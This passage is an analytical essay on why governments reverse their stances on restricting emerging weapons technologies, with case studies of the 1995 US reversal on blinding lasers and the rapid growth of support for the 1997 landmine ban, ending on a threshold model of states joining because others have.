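# What makes governments change their stance on restricting an emerging technology

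## What counts as a government changing its stance?

Governments sometimes reverse their position on banning or restricting a new technology. In 1995 the United States stopped opposing a ban on laser weapons designed to blind, and countries adopted the ban that October. In 2025 Finland gave notice that it was leaving the treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines, thirteen years after joining it. Governments have also moved in both directions on human cloning, on weapons that pick their own targets and, since 2023, on the safety of advanced AI systems. Explaining these changes requires a consistent definition of a change in stance, because a government's statements, votes, treaty signatures and actions come at different times and sometimes conflict.

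A government's stance is the position it has officially stated or voted for on restricting a technology. Officials' private doubts do not count, and neither does what an army does in the field. A shift is a move of at least one step, up or down, on a five-step position scale:

- **0, opposes new rules.** At UN weapons talks in 2022 Russia objected to any discussion of incendiary weapons, having refused the year before to set aside even one day for it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a bulletin from a group that monitors disarmament meetings.
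- **1, accepts talks or voluntary rules.** In November 2026 Russia and the United States went along with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action). As Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported from Geneva, the decision left the instrument's legal force open.
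- **2, supports binding rules.** Ninety-eight states took this position on autonomous weapons by the middle of the same conference, by the count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a campaign bulletin.
- **3, signs a treaty or passes a law.** The Marshall Islands signed the landmine ban in December 1997 and did not ratify it until March 2025, as recorded in ICBL's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the yearly survey by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines.
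- **4, has the rules in force.** The landmine ban bound Finland from 1 July 2012, according to the treaty secretariat's country page, Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Finland*.

The steps on the scale are in order but not evenly spaced. Going from 0 to 1 may take a few days of diplomats' time, while going from 2 to 4 can involve a parliamentary vote and the destruction of a stockpile. A government's place on the scale also applies only to a particular rule. The United States, for example, has accepted binding limits on how armies may use landmines but has never joined the treaty that bans them outright. A government that officially declares it wants to leave a rule has already changed its stance, even though the rule will bind it for months more.

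### Dating a shift

There are at least four possible dates for Finland's exit from the Ottawa Convention. The prime minister announced on 1 April 2025 that the government was preparing to withdraw. The public could comment on a draft proposal from 17 April to 16 May, and the proposal then went to Parliament and later to the President (Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland, *Government proposal on withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention submitted to Parliament*, 2025). Finland filed its notice on 10 July, and the withdrawal took effect on 10 January 2026.

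A change of stance dates from the first official text or vote, which for Finland was on 1 April. A cause has to come before its effect, so using a later date lets in false causes. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania filed their withdrawal notices on 27 June. If we date Finland's change from its own filing in July, those three notices appear to have influenced it, but Finland had announced its new stance twelve weeks before them. On 18 March, the defence ministers of the three Baltic states and Poland issued a joint statement recommending withdrawal. It came before Finland's announcement, so it remains a possible cause.

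The rule can date a change too late, because governments often make up their minds before they publish anything. A Finnish government review of the question, for example, ended in March 2025 and stayed unpublished. The first official text therefore gives the latest possible date for the decision, which may have been made weeks or months earlier.

A government's statements, votes, treaty commitments and practice can also conflict. According to ICBL, all five states that filed to leave the landmine treaty in 2025 (the three Baltic states, Finland and Poland) had until then voted for the yearly UN resolution promoting it, so their votes gave no warning. The Biden administration adopted a policy against exporting anti-personnel mines in June 2022, but in November 2024 it announced that it was sending some to Ukraine. Greece remains a full member of the landmine treaty although it missed its March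 2008 deadline for destroying its stockpile. Official positions are still better to track than practice, because they are public and dated, while practice is often secret and comes to light late. But they show what a government has committed itself to, which may not be what its armed forces do.

### How weapons treaties work

Much of the diplomacy runs through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, according to the United Nations' official register, *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*. Its prohibitions are in five separate protocols, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs lists as covering fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols and may add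 others later. A new protocol takes effect six months after the twentieth state consents to it, according to the text of the treaty in the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2004). The laser protocol was adopted on 13 October 1995 and took effect almost three years later, on 30 July 1998. CCW membership is thus a poor guide to a government's stance on any one weapon. In July 2023 the convention had 126 parties, of which 109 had accepted the laser protocol and 97 the one on explosive remnants.

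CCW members add protocols by consensus, so in practice one objecting state can block a decision. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026), a paper from the UN disarmament office, defines consensus as the absence of any formal objection. A state can join a consensus without agreeing with everything in the text, so its silence is weak evidence of support. The paper also notes that states can "hide behind" an objector whose view they share, so their silence is equally weak evidence that the objector stands alone.

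The consensus rule has a weaker legal basis than most delegates assume. Tim Caughley, then a fellow at the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out on the blog Disarmament Insight (2011) that the word "consensus" does not appear in Article 8 of the convention, which governs new protocols, or in the conference's rules of procedure. Under Article 8, protocols are adopted "in the same manner as this Convention", and states happened to adopt the convention by consensus. Some of them had opposed a strict consensus rule in 1980 but accepted consensus because they disagreed about little else. The members have continued to decide by consensus.

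The conference of November 2026 shows how this distorts the record. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, Løvold reports, both had been removed, after Russia reportedly objected; JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition together. Nearly every state present accepted the final text, which belongs at step 1 of the scale, but the majority had not moved down from step 2. They accepted the text because it was the most they could get, so judging their stance by it would record dozens of shifts that never happened.

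Votes in the UN General Assembly are much more revealing, because a majority can pass a resolution and the record shows how each state voted. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted the resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. States also vote on single paragraphs, which makes it possible to see exactly which phrase a government rejects. Ebo and Prizeman count 160 such votes in that session's disarmament committee. But Assembly resolutions are generally only recommendations, so a government can vote yes without committing itself to much.

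Governments can also use the UN General Assembly to get round a blocked negotiation. After Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3. Governments can instead negotiate outside the UN, as those that wanted a landmine ban did in 1997, at a conference in Oslo whose draft rules allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. They produced the Ottawa Treaty, which bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines.

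Signing a treaty does not usually make a state a party to it. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* describes signature as a sign of intent that obliges the state only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, which in many countries requires parliament's approval. A state that missed the signing period can accede instead, which has the same legal effect as signing and ratifying. Finland joined the Ottawa Treaty this way.

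Leaving a treaty is also a formal act. A CCW member must give a year's notice. The Ottawa Treaty requires six months' notice and a full explanation of the reasons, but a state that is at war when the six months run out stays bound until the war ends, according to the text on the UN Mine Action Service (UNMAS) site. That clause is relevant to Ukraine, which is at war. Ukraine has not withdrawn from the treaty as its neighbours have, and has instead declared that it is suspending the treaty's operation.

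### Four explanations, and what would count against them

The first possible explanation is the advisory process, a formal inquiry by appointed experts that reports to a government or parliament. If inquiries change governments' positions, the report should come before the shift, the new official text should adopt its findings or wording, and governments should move in the direction their experts recommended. The explanation fails where a government announces its position before appointing the panel, or where two governments receive much the same advice and go opposite ways. Finland's foreign ministry collected comments from 42 organisations and six private individuals on the withdrawal, but they all came in after the prime minister's announcement, so the consultation cannot have caused it.

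If public opinion drives a change in stance, polls should shift or the issue should become prominent before the government moves, and the effect should be larger where leaders face an election. A change in stance while opinion stays flat would be evidence against this explanation, as would a large majority that favours a ban for years without getting one. Timing is often hard to establish because pollsters tend to start asking about a subject once it is already in the news. It can also be unclear whose opinion is influencing the government. For example, the Finnish citizens' initiative of November 2024 for leaving the Ottawa Treaty came from a group of lawmakers and former defence and foreign-policy officials.

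Coalition pressure is pressure on a government from allied states, a growing group of supporting states, or an organised international campaign. If it is at work, governments should change their stance in clusters, with the closest partners of the early movers going next. There may be a tipping point, a number of supporters beyond which further governments join mainly because others have. Governments that move alone are evidence against coalition pressure, as are those that hold out while the group around them grows, such as the 31 states still outside the Ottawa Treaty in late 2025. Clusters alone don't establish coalition pressure, because neighbours who face the same danger will also move together without influencing each other.

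A military assessment is a judgement by armed forces or defence experts of how useful a weapon is and how much losing it would weaken defence. If these assessments determine a government's stance, they should change before the stance does, and in the same direction. Latvia's armed forces advised against leaving the Ottawa Treaty in January 2024, and Estonia's commander said in December 2024 that there was no need to leave. Both countries' defence ministers recommended leaving in March 2025. Either the assessments changed in between, which would fit this explanation, or the ministers overrode them, which would count against it.

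Other explanations could produce the same patterns. One is a change of government. If new leaders bring their own position with them, the shift should follow soon after they take office, and their successors may well undo it. Another is a new threat. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, reports that the departing states gave Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine as their reason. That threat may well have been necessary, but it does not by itself explain the timing, since Russia invaded in February 2022 and the five governments moved to leave in 2025.

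The last rival explanation is that governments accept some bans because they give up little by doing so. The laser protocol prohibits use and transfer, but the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) points out that it does not prevent states from developing or stockpiling the weapons and has no provision for checking compliance. A draft CCW protocol on cluster munitions in 2011 would have outlawed mainly munitions that were already more than thirty years old. If this explanation is right, governments will accept bans on weapons they do not own or no longer want and refuse equally well-argued bans on weapons they value. It overlaps with the military explanation, since governments give up little when a weapon has low military value. They can also give up little when the weapon is valuable but the ban is weakly drafted.

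### Why refusals and reversals belong in the comparison

Most writing about weapons bans starts from the bans that exist, which is a bad way to find causes. Suppose campaigners were active before nine out of ten successful bans, and also before 27 out of 30 failed attempts. The share is 90 per cent in both groups, so the likelihood ratio (how much more often a sign appears before a shift than when no shift follows) is 1, and the presence of a campaign does not help predict the outcome. Someone who looked only at the ten successes could not discover this, and might take the 90 per cent as strong evidence that campaigning works.

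An international campaign preceded the landmine ban, but another has pressed for a treaty on autonomous weapons and none exists. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons shelved talks on mines other than anti-personnel mines in 2007 and never agreed a protocol on cluster munitions. The Conference on Disarmament, the UN's standing negotiating body in Geneva, has held no substantive negotiations for more than 25 years. In each of these cases, some governments were asked to change their stance and did not, and an explanation of why governments change has to account for them too.

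Reversals help test explanations of why governments change their stance. A study of the landmine ban covering events only up to 2012 would have counted Finland as a late success, but Finland has since left the treaty. According to Abramson, the departures of 2025 and 2026 are the most from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. If governments joined because others were joining, departures should spread in the same way. If they gave up mines because their armies saw little use for them, they should return to mines when the military value rises, starting in countries where the armies, and not only the ministers, had changed their minds.

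## Why did the United States stop opposing a ban on blinding lasers?

In January 1995 the United States was alone in opposing a treaty on blinding lasers. It announced its support on 1 September, and a conference in Vienna adopted the treaty on 13 October. Sweden and Switzerland had first sought a ban nine years earlier. Most likely, the Pentagon's leaders saw little use for the weapons, and publicity, Congress and an approaching production decision pushed them to settle the matter that summer. The Army, which was about to buy the first such weapon, never agreed.

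### What the weapons did, and why lawyers thought them legal

Armies began using lasers in the 1960s to measure the distance to targets, and later to guide bombs. In a laser weapon, the beam does the damage. The eye is vulnerable because its lens focuses the beam onto a small point on the retina, making it about 100,000 times more intense, according to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995). A beam with a wavelength between about 400 and 1,400 nanometres passes through the front of the eye, burns the retina and can burst its blood vessels. Doctors cannot reverse the injury. Victims usually lose their central vision rather than all sight, according to McCall's *Blinded by the Light* (1997), but they can no longer read, drive or aim a rifle.

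The most advanced American model was the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), which clipped onto an M-16 rifle and weighed 42 pounds with its power unit. The Army described it as a device for finding and jamming enemy optics, but also said it could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet. "Optics" could mean binoculars as well as electronic sensors. The laser would overload a sensor's electronics, but binoculars would concentrate the beam and injure the person looking through them.

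The laws of war forbid weapons that cause "unnecessary suffering", meaning more harm than the military purpose requires. In September 1988 the Army's chief lawyer concluded that blinding enemy soldiers with a laser did not break this rule. The reasoning, as described in *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters 1996), was that laser injuries were more humane than those from comparable weapons, that many ordinary wounds also last beyond a war, and that no law required armies to design weapons that avoid lasting wounds. Army lawyers repeated the conclusion for the LCMS in 1994, adding that soldiers would use lasers only at ranges where the enemy already risked death from lawful weapons. American diplomats shortened this to the argument that it is better to blind than to kill.

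Opponents replied that death was the wrong comparison, because conventional weapons such as rifles kill only about a quarter of the people they hit, and about half of the wounded return to duty within fifty days. A laser that reaches the retina is likely to disable its victim for life. Armies also meant to use lasers alongside guns. A gunner can't easily tell whether the beam has blinded anyone, so he has a reason to shoot as well, and a newly blinded soldier is easy to kill. Lasers might therefore leave as many dead as before and many more blind. Human Rights Watch also found it odd that officials defended blinding as better than killing while denying that their lasers were meant to blind.

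The dispute was about whether to compare blinding with the worst injury a lawful weapon may cause one soldier or with the injuries wounded soldiers usually suffer. Existing law didn't clearly settle this, so the Army's position was defensible, and anyone who wanted to ban the weapons needed a new treaty.

### From the Swedish and Swiss proposal to the American refusal

At the International Conference of the Red Cross in 1986, Sweden and Switzerland proposed a resolution that would have declared the use of lasers against people illegal. A few states with an interest in the weapons objected. Most of the others thought such lasers were science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* by Doswald-Beck (1996), a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) who took part in the later negotiations. The conference settled for a general appeal to take care in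 developing new weapons.

The ICRC then held four meetings of experts to find out whether the problem was real. The first, in June 1989, brought together weapons specialists, eye doctors, psychologists and lawyers. Laser and eye specialists examined the technology in mid-1990. That November, surgeons and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war injuries, partly to test the claim that blindness was no worse. At the last meeting, in April 1991, 37 government officials from 22 countries, attending in a personal capacity, discussed the law. They disagreed about whether blinding with lasers was already illegal, but the vast majority favoured a specific rule and suggested a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

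Nothing came of this until governments agreed to hold a review conference of the convention. The conference was meant to tighten the rules on landmines, and it left room for other proposals only because Sweden kept pressing for it. When preparatory talks reached lasers in August 1994, twelve of the thirteen countries that spoke supported a ban, including Russia. By January 1995, 25 countries supported one. France and Britain wanted wording that would protect soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder, but they accepted the idea of a protocol.

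The United States did not stop opposing a ban. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) quotes Michael Matheson, the State Department lawyer who spoke for the government, as saying that the difficulties for legitimate military lasers would "outweigh any arguable humanitarian benefits". When Senator Patrick Leahy and Representatives Lane Evans and Ronald Dellums wrote to the administration asking it to change course, President Clinton answered on 1 February that negotiations on lasers would draw attention away from landmines. Peters, a consultant to Human Rights Watch, calls this unconvincing, since the three were leading campaigners against landmines. Because the convention operated by consensus, the American objection was enough to stop a protocol.

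### What changed between February and September 1995

Several things changed in those seven months, though the proposal and the Army's legal opinion hardly did. In the spring the Chinese company Norinco offered a tripod-mounted laser, the ZM-87, at an arms fair in South-East Asia. Its sales leaflet listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes as a major use, and Norinco gave the range for eye injury as two to three kilometres.

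In May Human Rights Watch (1995) published details of ten American laser weapon programmes, many previously unknown to the public, and reported that the Army hoped for approval in June to start producing the LCMS. Doswald-Beck credits this report, the press coverage and further contacts by the ICRC with prompting a high-level Pentagon study of the weapons and of American opposition to a protocol. As a campaigner herself, she had reason to rate the campaign highly, but the dates fit her account. Arkin adds a cause inside the military. The American force covering the UN withdrawal from Somalia had taken three experimental lasers there in January, and its commander, Lieutenant General Anthony Zinni, had forbidden his troops to dazzle people with them.

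On 31 July, 51 members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary William Perry, asking him to prohibit the deliberate use of lasers to blind. The Pentagon had already begun its review, but the letter showed that the three legislators Clinton had turned down in February now had wider support in Congress. On 1 September Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and supported negotiations to ban their use. He and General John Shalikashvili, the country's most senior military officer, had personally agreed on the new position.

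The weapons' poor record made the decision easier. By some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons since the 1970s without fully fielding one. In July 1995 the Army admitted that it still had no specific tactics for using them. Perry found little support among senior officers for blinding as a way of fighting. His deputy under-secretary for policy, Jan Lodal, said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it and that many people were uncomfortable with blinding "whether legal or not". Perry could therefore change the policy without deciding that the lawyers had been wrong.

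Low military value doesn't explain when the United States changed its position, though, because the lasers had been disappointing for years. A general who favoured them complained in February 1994 that hundreds of millions of dollars had produced nothing in the field. Some of the evidence also comes from officials explaining a decision they had already made, so it deserves less weight. The Army's admission in July is better evidence, since it came before the decision and from the service that wanted the weapon.

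McCall considers the Chinese laser possibly the greatest single spur to the international ban, and a contributor to the American reversal. It gave the Pentagon a practical reason to want a treaty. Kenneth Bacon, Perry's spokesman, said in October that the United States had a chance to "stop a proliferation of a new and dangerous weapon". But when American officials had worried about foreign lasers before, the United States had pursued its own. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger warned in 1987 that the Soviet Union could field lasers against soldiers, and American development continued. The Marine Corps responded to the same danger in the 1990s by asking for a laser weapon of its own. A rival's weapon gives leaders a reason to support a ban only if they think their own side would gain little from having it too.

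Pressure from other governments seems to have mattered less. The support of 25 governments in January had not changed the American position, and Doswald-Beck and Arkin attribute the change mainly to campaigners, Congress and the Pentagon itself. The review conference did set a deadline, because once it opened on 25 September the United States could only have kept opposing a ban by blocking a widely supported protocol in public. The ICRC's expert meetings supplied the medical evidence and the idea of a protocol, but they can't explain the timing, because American policy stayed the same for four years after the last one. The influence of voters is harder to assess. Newspaper articles about a ban were mostly favourable, but the public paid far more attention to landmines.

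The United States probably would not have reversed its position if the weapons had been more valuable. The publicity and the LCMS production decision determined the timing. Fewer than a tenth of the 535 members of Congress signed the letter of 31 July, and the Pentagon could probably have ignored them if its senior officers had valued the weapon.

### What the Pentagon gave up and what it kept

The Vienna protocol closely follows Perry's statement. Article 1 prohibits states from using laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause "permanent blindness to unenhanced vision" and from transferring them to anyone.

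Negotiators disagreed about what "specifically" meant. The French delegation took it to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any laser with a second purpose. The Americans said it covered weapons for which blinding was only one function, and the ICRC persuaded them to put that in the text. Article 1 therefore applies to lasers designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". This made the ban wider than the wording of Perry's policy required.

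The term "unenhanced vision" narrows the ban. The article defines it as the naked eye or an eye with "corrective eyesight devices", which the American delegation explained as glasses or contact lenses. A soldier looking through binoculars or a gunsight falls outside the definition. Article 3 also exempts blinding as an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate laser use, including use against optical equipment. The text allows two readings of how far these limits go. Arkin reads it as protecting only the naked eye, while Doswald-Beck argues that the injury to someone using binoculars can't be called incidental, because the laser blinds that person and leaves the binoculars undamaged.

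The United States also kept a broader principle out of the protocol. The ICRC had wanted a rule that "blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited", and most states would have accepted a ban on using laser weapons in that way. The American and British delegations feared that soldiers using laser rangefinders might face war crimes charges. Germany answered that soldiers were more likely to be blinded by lasers than charged with using them. As a compromise, Article 2 requires states to take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness, including training, which places the duty on the state rather than on individual soldiers. Ten states also asked for a ban on production, but the negotiators dropped it after four objected that it would need inspections.

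The Pentagon thus kept its rangefinders, target designators, lasers for use against sensors, and dazzlers, which are meant to blind only for a short time. It also remained free to develop new weapons. Perry's policy did not obviously rule out the LCMS either. On 31 August, the day before his statement, the Army awarded Lockheed Sanders a contract to produce it, starting with 20 weapons for $12 million. The contract later grew to 50 weapons and 25 training units for $16.8 million, and the Army planned to buy about 2,500 weapons eventually.

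After the statement, the Army said it would continue the LCMS programme because it had not designed the weapon specifically to blind. On 5 October, while negotiators in Vienna were settling the protocol's wording, Deputy Defense Secretary John White ordered the programme stopped. General Ronald Griffith, the Army's vice chief of staff, complied but wrote that the LCMS was "fully consistent" with Pentagon policy and the law of war, according to *Army Halts Work on Lasers That Blind* (1995), an Associated Press story in the Roanoke Times. Lockheed Sanders had not yet built any of the weapons on order. The Army had already spent $23 million on the project, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out*. The same article reported Bacon's explanation that the weapon was of little real value and that its backpack was too heavy for a soldier to carry anything else.

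The cancellation counts against the idea that the United States accepted a ban only because the wording did not require it to give up anything. Civilian leaders gave up a weapon that the Army wanted and believed it could lawfully keep. But they did not value it much, and parts of the work may have survived. Human Rights Watch wrote in *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998) that the Pentagon appeared to be modifying earlier blinding lasers, including the LCMS, for use as dazzlers.

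### Ratification and the ban since 1995

On 1 September 1995 the United States moved from 0 to 2 on the position scale, from opposing any new rule to supporting a binding one. It took more than thirteen years to move further. Clinton promised to abide by the protocol, but the Senate had not approved it when it took effect for its first parties in July 1998, and the United States did not accept it until 21 January 2009. Under the convention, the protocol became binding on the United States six months later, which put it at step 4.

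On 1 November 1995, soon after states agreed to the ban in Vienna, an Army lawyer wrote in a preliminary analysis that they had meant to prohibit only mass blinding and had not made it illegal to blind an individual enemy soldier. Leahy and Evans protested to Perry. In May 1996 Perry replied that the protocol and Pentagon policy both protected individual combatants, and that he did not intend to fund the development of weapons that American forces could not use. Without that reply, the Army lawyer's interpretation might have become the official one.

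It is harder to say how well other states have complied, because the protocol provides for no inspections. Doswald-Beck saw signs in 1996 that Norinco had taken its ZM-87 laser off the market, but the company seems to have kept making it until 2000 and to have produced about 22 in all. The United States has since alleged that Russian, Chinese and North Korean forces may have used the ZM-87, but this is disputed. Individual incidents are difficult to attribute. After a laser injured two American helicopter crew members over Bosnia in October 1998, the Pentagon could not say where the beam had come from, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1998). American pilots reported more than 350 laser illuminations in the Middle East between January and July 2018, none of which caused permanent injury.

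As far as the public record shows, the ban on lasers built to blind permanently has held up to 2026. There have been accusations, but no well-documented case of an army using one in battle. Development of dazzlers has continued. The US Air Force built a prototype rifle, the PHASR, which falls outside the protocol because its low-intensity laser blinds people only temporarily. A beam that dazzles at one distance can blind permanently at a shorter one, so an army that fields dazzlers relies on its soldiers to judge whether a target is too close.

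## Why did most governments come round to banning landmines within two years?

The Vienna conference that banned blinding lasers in October 1995 reached no agreement on its main subject, landmines. About twenty governments wanted to ban anti-personnel mines outright at the time. In December 1997, 122 governments signed a treaty banning them. Pressure from campaigners and from the growing group of supporting states explains much of why this happened so quickly, but it worked best on governments that gave up little by joining. Britain and France, two of the most important governments to change position, did so after elections, and most of the states with very large stocks of mines did not join.

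An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes close. Armies lay them to slow an attacker and to stop enemy soldiers from lifting anti-tank mines. One can cost as little as three dollars, according to *Security and Human Rights in Conflict*, Bae's (2003) master's thesis on which states joined the ban. A buried mine can stay live for decades and injures whoever treads on it. Argentina laid mines in the Falklands in 1982 that dated from the Second World War.

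### Counting the supporters

*The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* (Rutherford, 2000) points out that every government still agreed in 1994 that landmines were legal. A protocol to the CCW already limited how armies could use them, and few people outside the military took an interest. Belgium passed the first national law banning them in March 1995. *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development* (Petrova, 2019) reconstructs the number of states supporting a ban month by month. The figures below come from that paper, except for 60 in May 1997 and 74 in June, which come from other counts. The shares assume a total of 193 states.

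| Date | States | Share | What counted as support |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1995 | 18 | 9% | Statement or national policy favouring a ban |
| October 1995 | 21 | 11% | The same |
| April 1996 | 34 | 18% | The same |
| October 1996 | 50 | 26% | Taking full part in Canada's conference |
| May 1997 | 60 | 31% | Support for a ban |
| June 1997 | 74, then 97 | 38%, then 50% | For the 97, endorsing a declaration in Brussels |
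| December 1997 | 122 | 63% | Signing the treaty |

Sources disagree on how many states supported a ban early on. Petrova's figures come from lists kept by the ICBL, the main campaign group, which wanted the number to look large. *Reversing the Gun Sights* (Price, 1998), the best-known account of the campaign, puts support in September 1995 at only a handful of states. The two sources probably differ on how firm a government's statement had to be to count as support.

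The table also mixes different kinds of support. Full participants in the October 1996 conference promised to work for the earliest possible binding ban, but one of them, the United States, has never signed the treaty. That December more than 150 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution urging a treaty and none voted against it, but five months later only about 60 supported the ban that Canada was organising. On the position scale, the figures up to June 1997 show moves to step 2 at most, and only the last figure shows moves to step 3.

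### How the campaign worked

Six organisations, including Handicap International and Human Rights Watch, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in 1992. By 1999 it had more than 1,400 member groups in about 90 countries. It began by publicising how many people mines hurt, though the figures were rough. Rutherford gives more than 24,000 deaths a year and Bae gives about 26,000 people killed or maimed, so they disagree on whether the total includes the wounded. One widely repeated estimate put 110 million mines in the ground, while the US State Department's 1998 estimate was 59 to 69 million. But even by the lowest estimates, most victims were civilians, and opponents had no better data to dispute this.

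Rutherford argues that the campaigners put mines on governments' agenda through statistics and the stories of individual victims. The campaigners also had some luck. Rutherford quotes Mark Gwozdecky, a Canadian diplomat, as saying that arms control negotiators had little else to work on at the time.

Campaigners then compared mines with chemical weapons. Price calls this move grafting because it attaches a new rule to one that people already accept. Governments had given up poison gas, although it could be useful in battle, partly because an army cannot confine it to soldiers, and the same is true of mines. A government that accepted the ban on gas therefore could not defend mines just by showing that they worked. The comparison was weak in one respect, because nearly all armies had used mines but few had relied on gas.

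The campaign also shifted the burden of proof. Critics of a weapon normally had to show that it broke the law, but campaigners asked governments to show that the military value of mines outweighed the harm to civilians. The Red Cross commissioned a study of what mines had achieved in past wars. Defence ministries had seldom had to make this case in public, and Rutherford counts the incoherence of their arguments among the campaign's advantages. After May 1996, for example, the American government defended its newer mines as safe because they destroyed themselves after a set time, while keeping the right to use older, long-lived ones in Korea.

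None of this could produce a ban inside the CCW, because of its consensus rule. When its members met again in Geneva in April 1996, they were clearly going to do no more than tighten the existing protocol. On 22 April, the opening day, Canada said it would invite the states that wanted to go further to a separate meeting. Fifty states and 24 observers came to Ottawa that October, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). At the end of the meeting the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to come back in December 1997 to sign a finished treaty, without having consulted most of them.

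The fourteen months that followed became known as the Ottawa process. Austria drafted a text, and supporters discussed it in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels before negotiating the final version in Oslo in September 1997. Any state could take part, and no single state could block the others. The fixed signing date in December also made it awkward for governments to delay, because their absence would be public.

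At Oslo, the United States asked to keep mines in Korea, to exempt the anti-personnel mines it packed together with anti-tank mines, and to delay some of the obligations. Most delegations refused, although no other country's membership would have mattered more. They feared that one exception would lead to others, and that a weapon could hardly become unacceptable if the strongest army in the world was allowed to use it. The Americans withdrew their proposals, and the conference adopted a ban without exceptions. Members have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields, though they can ask for up to ten more years for clearance, as Adachi notes in *Why Japan Signed the Mine Ban Treaty*. Two years earlier, by contrast, the negotiators of the laser protocol had accepted limits that the Pentagon wanted.

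### Early converts and followers

If a government changes its stance because others have, the change should come after the group of governments supporting a ban has grown, and there should be no new leadership, military advice or threat at home that would explain it. Few of the well-known cases fit this pattern.

Petrova argues that early supporters of a ban wanted leadership and praise, and that shaming and imitation mattered less than most scholars assume. The Belgian parliament passed its ban after pressure from campaigners at home, at a time when, by Petrova's count, only twelve states supported one. Canada had argued for tighter rules rather than a ban, but in January 1996 it suspended the use, production and export of mines. Only 24 states then supported a ban, too few to make Canada look isolated. American, Russian and Chinese opposition even helped the ban, because it gave smaller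 states a chance to stand out. *Status-Seeking and Non-Hegemonic Normative Development*, a separate conference paper by Petrova, applies this argument to African and Latin American governments, which wanted to show their independence and raise their standing.

That account fits Canada well, but much of the evidence about Canada comes from people who were proud of what they did. *The Cascade of Global Norms* (Lemieux, 2018) traced the process through interviews, all with Canadians from the coalition that had run it, and found that trust between officials and campaigners had been essential.

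South Africa announced a ban on landmines in February 1997, days before a large International Campaign to Ban Landmines conference in neighbouring Mozambique. It had made and exported mines under apartheid, so the ban was a real concession, and Nelson Mandela's government had unusual moral authority. In May it hosted a landmine conference for African states. Many of those governments signed the treaty in December, and South Africa probably influenced more of them than Canada did.

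Britain and France are harder to classify. Both made mines, and both had moved partway toward a ban before 1997. The British Conservative government supported a worldwide ban in principle but planned to keep some mines until one existed. Labour had promised a ban before it won the election of 1 May 1997, and on 21 May the new foreign secretary, Robin Cook, announced an end to production and trade and a halt to use while the treaty was under negotiation. In France the left won the parliamentary election on 1 June, and within weeks the new government said it would sign. The timing suggests that the change of government caused the shift in policy. Labour made its promise when fewer than a third of states supported a ban, and support did not surge between the promise and the announcement. Pressure from abroad may still have helped persuade Labour to put the promise in its manifesto.

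Japan, Australia, Greece and Poland joined in the last months. Japan and Australia had preferred talks in the Conference on Disarmament, where Russia and China would have had a veto. Japan changed its position partly for domestic reasons. Keizo Obuchi became foreign minister in September 1997 and reopened a question that the defence establishment had considered closed. Australia is a better example of a government following others. The same government was in office throughout, and it decided to sign in November, after Britain, Canada, New Zealand and most of western Europe had committed themselves and the ICBL had won the Nobel Peace Prize.

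Greece and Poland also signed in December 1997, despite worries about their borders, because they did not want to be left out. The group they joined had much less influence over what they did next. Australia and Japan had both ratified by early 1999, but Greece did not ratify until 2003 and Poland did not until 2012. Poland has since become one of five European states to leave the treaty.

### A model of joining because others have

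The sociologist Mark Granovetter described in 1978 how a crowd can form when each person waits for enough others to act first. Applied to a treaty, the model gives every state a threshold, meaning the share of all states that must already be in before it joins. Call the share that is in today *x*, and let F(*x*) be the proportion of states whose threshold is at or below *x*. All of those states join, so the share in the next period is:

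x(next period) = F(x)

Support grows as long as F(*x*) is larger than *x*, and stops where the two are equal.

Suppose there are ten states, and each will join a ban once a certain share of the ten has joined. These thresholds are 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90 per cent. The first state joins whatever the others do, which brings the share to 10 per cent. That is enough for the second state to join, which is enough for the third, until all ten are in. If the second state's threshold were 20 per cent instead of 10, only the first state would join. Two groups of governments with almost identical attitudes can therefore end up with 100 per cent and 10 per cent membership.

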